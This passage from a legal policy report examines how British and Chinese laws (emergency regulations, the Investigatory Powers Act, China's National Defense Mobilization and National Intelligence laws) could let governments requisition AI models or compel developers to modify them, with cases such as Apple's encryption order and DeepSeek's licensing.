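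The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven days if Parliament does not approve them. Courts can strike them down for violating human rights, including the right to property, so ministers would take a legal risk if they paid no compensation. Anyone who disobeys the regulations faces at most three months in prison. Ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

No British requisition of an AI model or other software has come to light, but the government has reportedly tried to make a software company change its product. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can order telecommunications operators, a category that includes many internet companies, to remain able to give the authorities access to data. In February 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received such an order covering its encrypted cloud storage. Apple withdrew its strongest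 encryption option from British users and challenged the government in a special tribunal.

That order concerned surveillance, not military supply, and it is unclear whether an AI developer would count as a telecommunications operator. If it did, a more relevant provision of the Act would let the home secretary require it to provide services that help an intelligence agency do its work. A judicial commissioner must approve such an order. Because the company may not reveal the order without permission, the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none exist.

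### China

China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 applies when the standing committee of the national legislature orders a full or partial mobilization in response to a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. If the threat is direct and immediate, the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can act before the committee gives that order, reporting to it as they do so. The revised National Defense Law, in force since 2021, added threats to China's "development interests" as a ground for mobilization, which could cover many more situations.

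After mobilization, local governments can requisition civilian resources if state reserves cannot meet the need in time. The law defines these resources as facilities, equipment, sites and other materials. A developer's data center easily fits this definition, and by taking the servers the state would also get any weights stored on them. It is less clear whether "materials" includes a copy of the weights without the servers. The law also provides for the state to return what it takes. This rule suits physical property, but returning a file means little if officials have copied it.

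Companies must also fill military orders and carry out the military production assigned to them. The law imposes a duty of service on telecommunications companies, defense research bodies and others. Officials could plausibly treat an AI developer the same way and order it to supply its model, but they would have to infer that power from the law's general wording.

The Chinese law is more explicit than the others about changing a product. If the military needs a requisitioned resource altered, the organization given the task must follow the military's plan, and the state pays. A company that obstructs the alteration can be fined. The drafters were probably thinking of ships and vehicles, but the provision would be a natural basis for an order to remove a model's trained refusals.

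If a company refuses, the Chinese government can force it to comply. In wartime, managers responsible for a serious refusal of a military order face up to five years in prison, and longer if the consequences are especially grave. A company can normally sue over a requisition or the compensation for it, but Chinese courts cannot hear cases about acts of state in matters such as national defense. A developer might therefore be able to challenge the compensation a county government pays, but not the mobilization that led to it.

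China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies even without a mobilization. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies, including military ones, ask for the help they need. An intelligence agency could cite both articles to request a model for sorting intercepted messages, but an infantry unit that wanted the same model to control a drone would have a much weaker claim, because controlling a drone is not intelligence work.

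The law does not mention changes to a product. Its requisition clause lists vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, but not software. With approval, officers can also obtain relevant files and materials, which might include model weights. The stated penalties are for obstructing intelligence work, and it is uncertain whether refusal alone would count as obstruction.

Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to cooperate extends. In 2018, lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, acting for the telecommunications company Huawei, told American regulators that the law did not authorize officials to make equipment manufacturers install back doors. The American legal scholar Donald Clarke replied that the law's text matters less than whether a company could resist in practice, given how little independence Chinese courts have from the Communist Party. His objection is serious, but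 it does not show that officials have used the law to compel an AI developer.

No such case is on record under either law, and China is not known to have ordered a national mobilization since 2010. An order might never become public, as in Britain, because the intelligence law imposes a duty of secrecy. Ordinary emergency requisition is better documented. In February 2020 the city of Dali seized a shipment of masks on its way to Chongqing. Higher authorities made the city return the masks and punished the officials responsible, so local governments' freedom to requisition goods has limits.

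The Chinese company DeepSeek released some of its earlier models under a license that banned military use "in any way". In January 2025 it released its R1 model under a standard open-source license without that ban. No public record suggests that the government demanded the change, and many developers use the same license. Procurement notices later showed Chinese military units seeking systems built on DeepSeek's models. The military could get the models without a requisition order because DeepSeek had published the weights for anyone to download.
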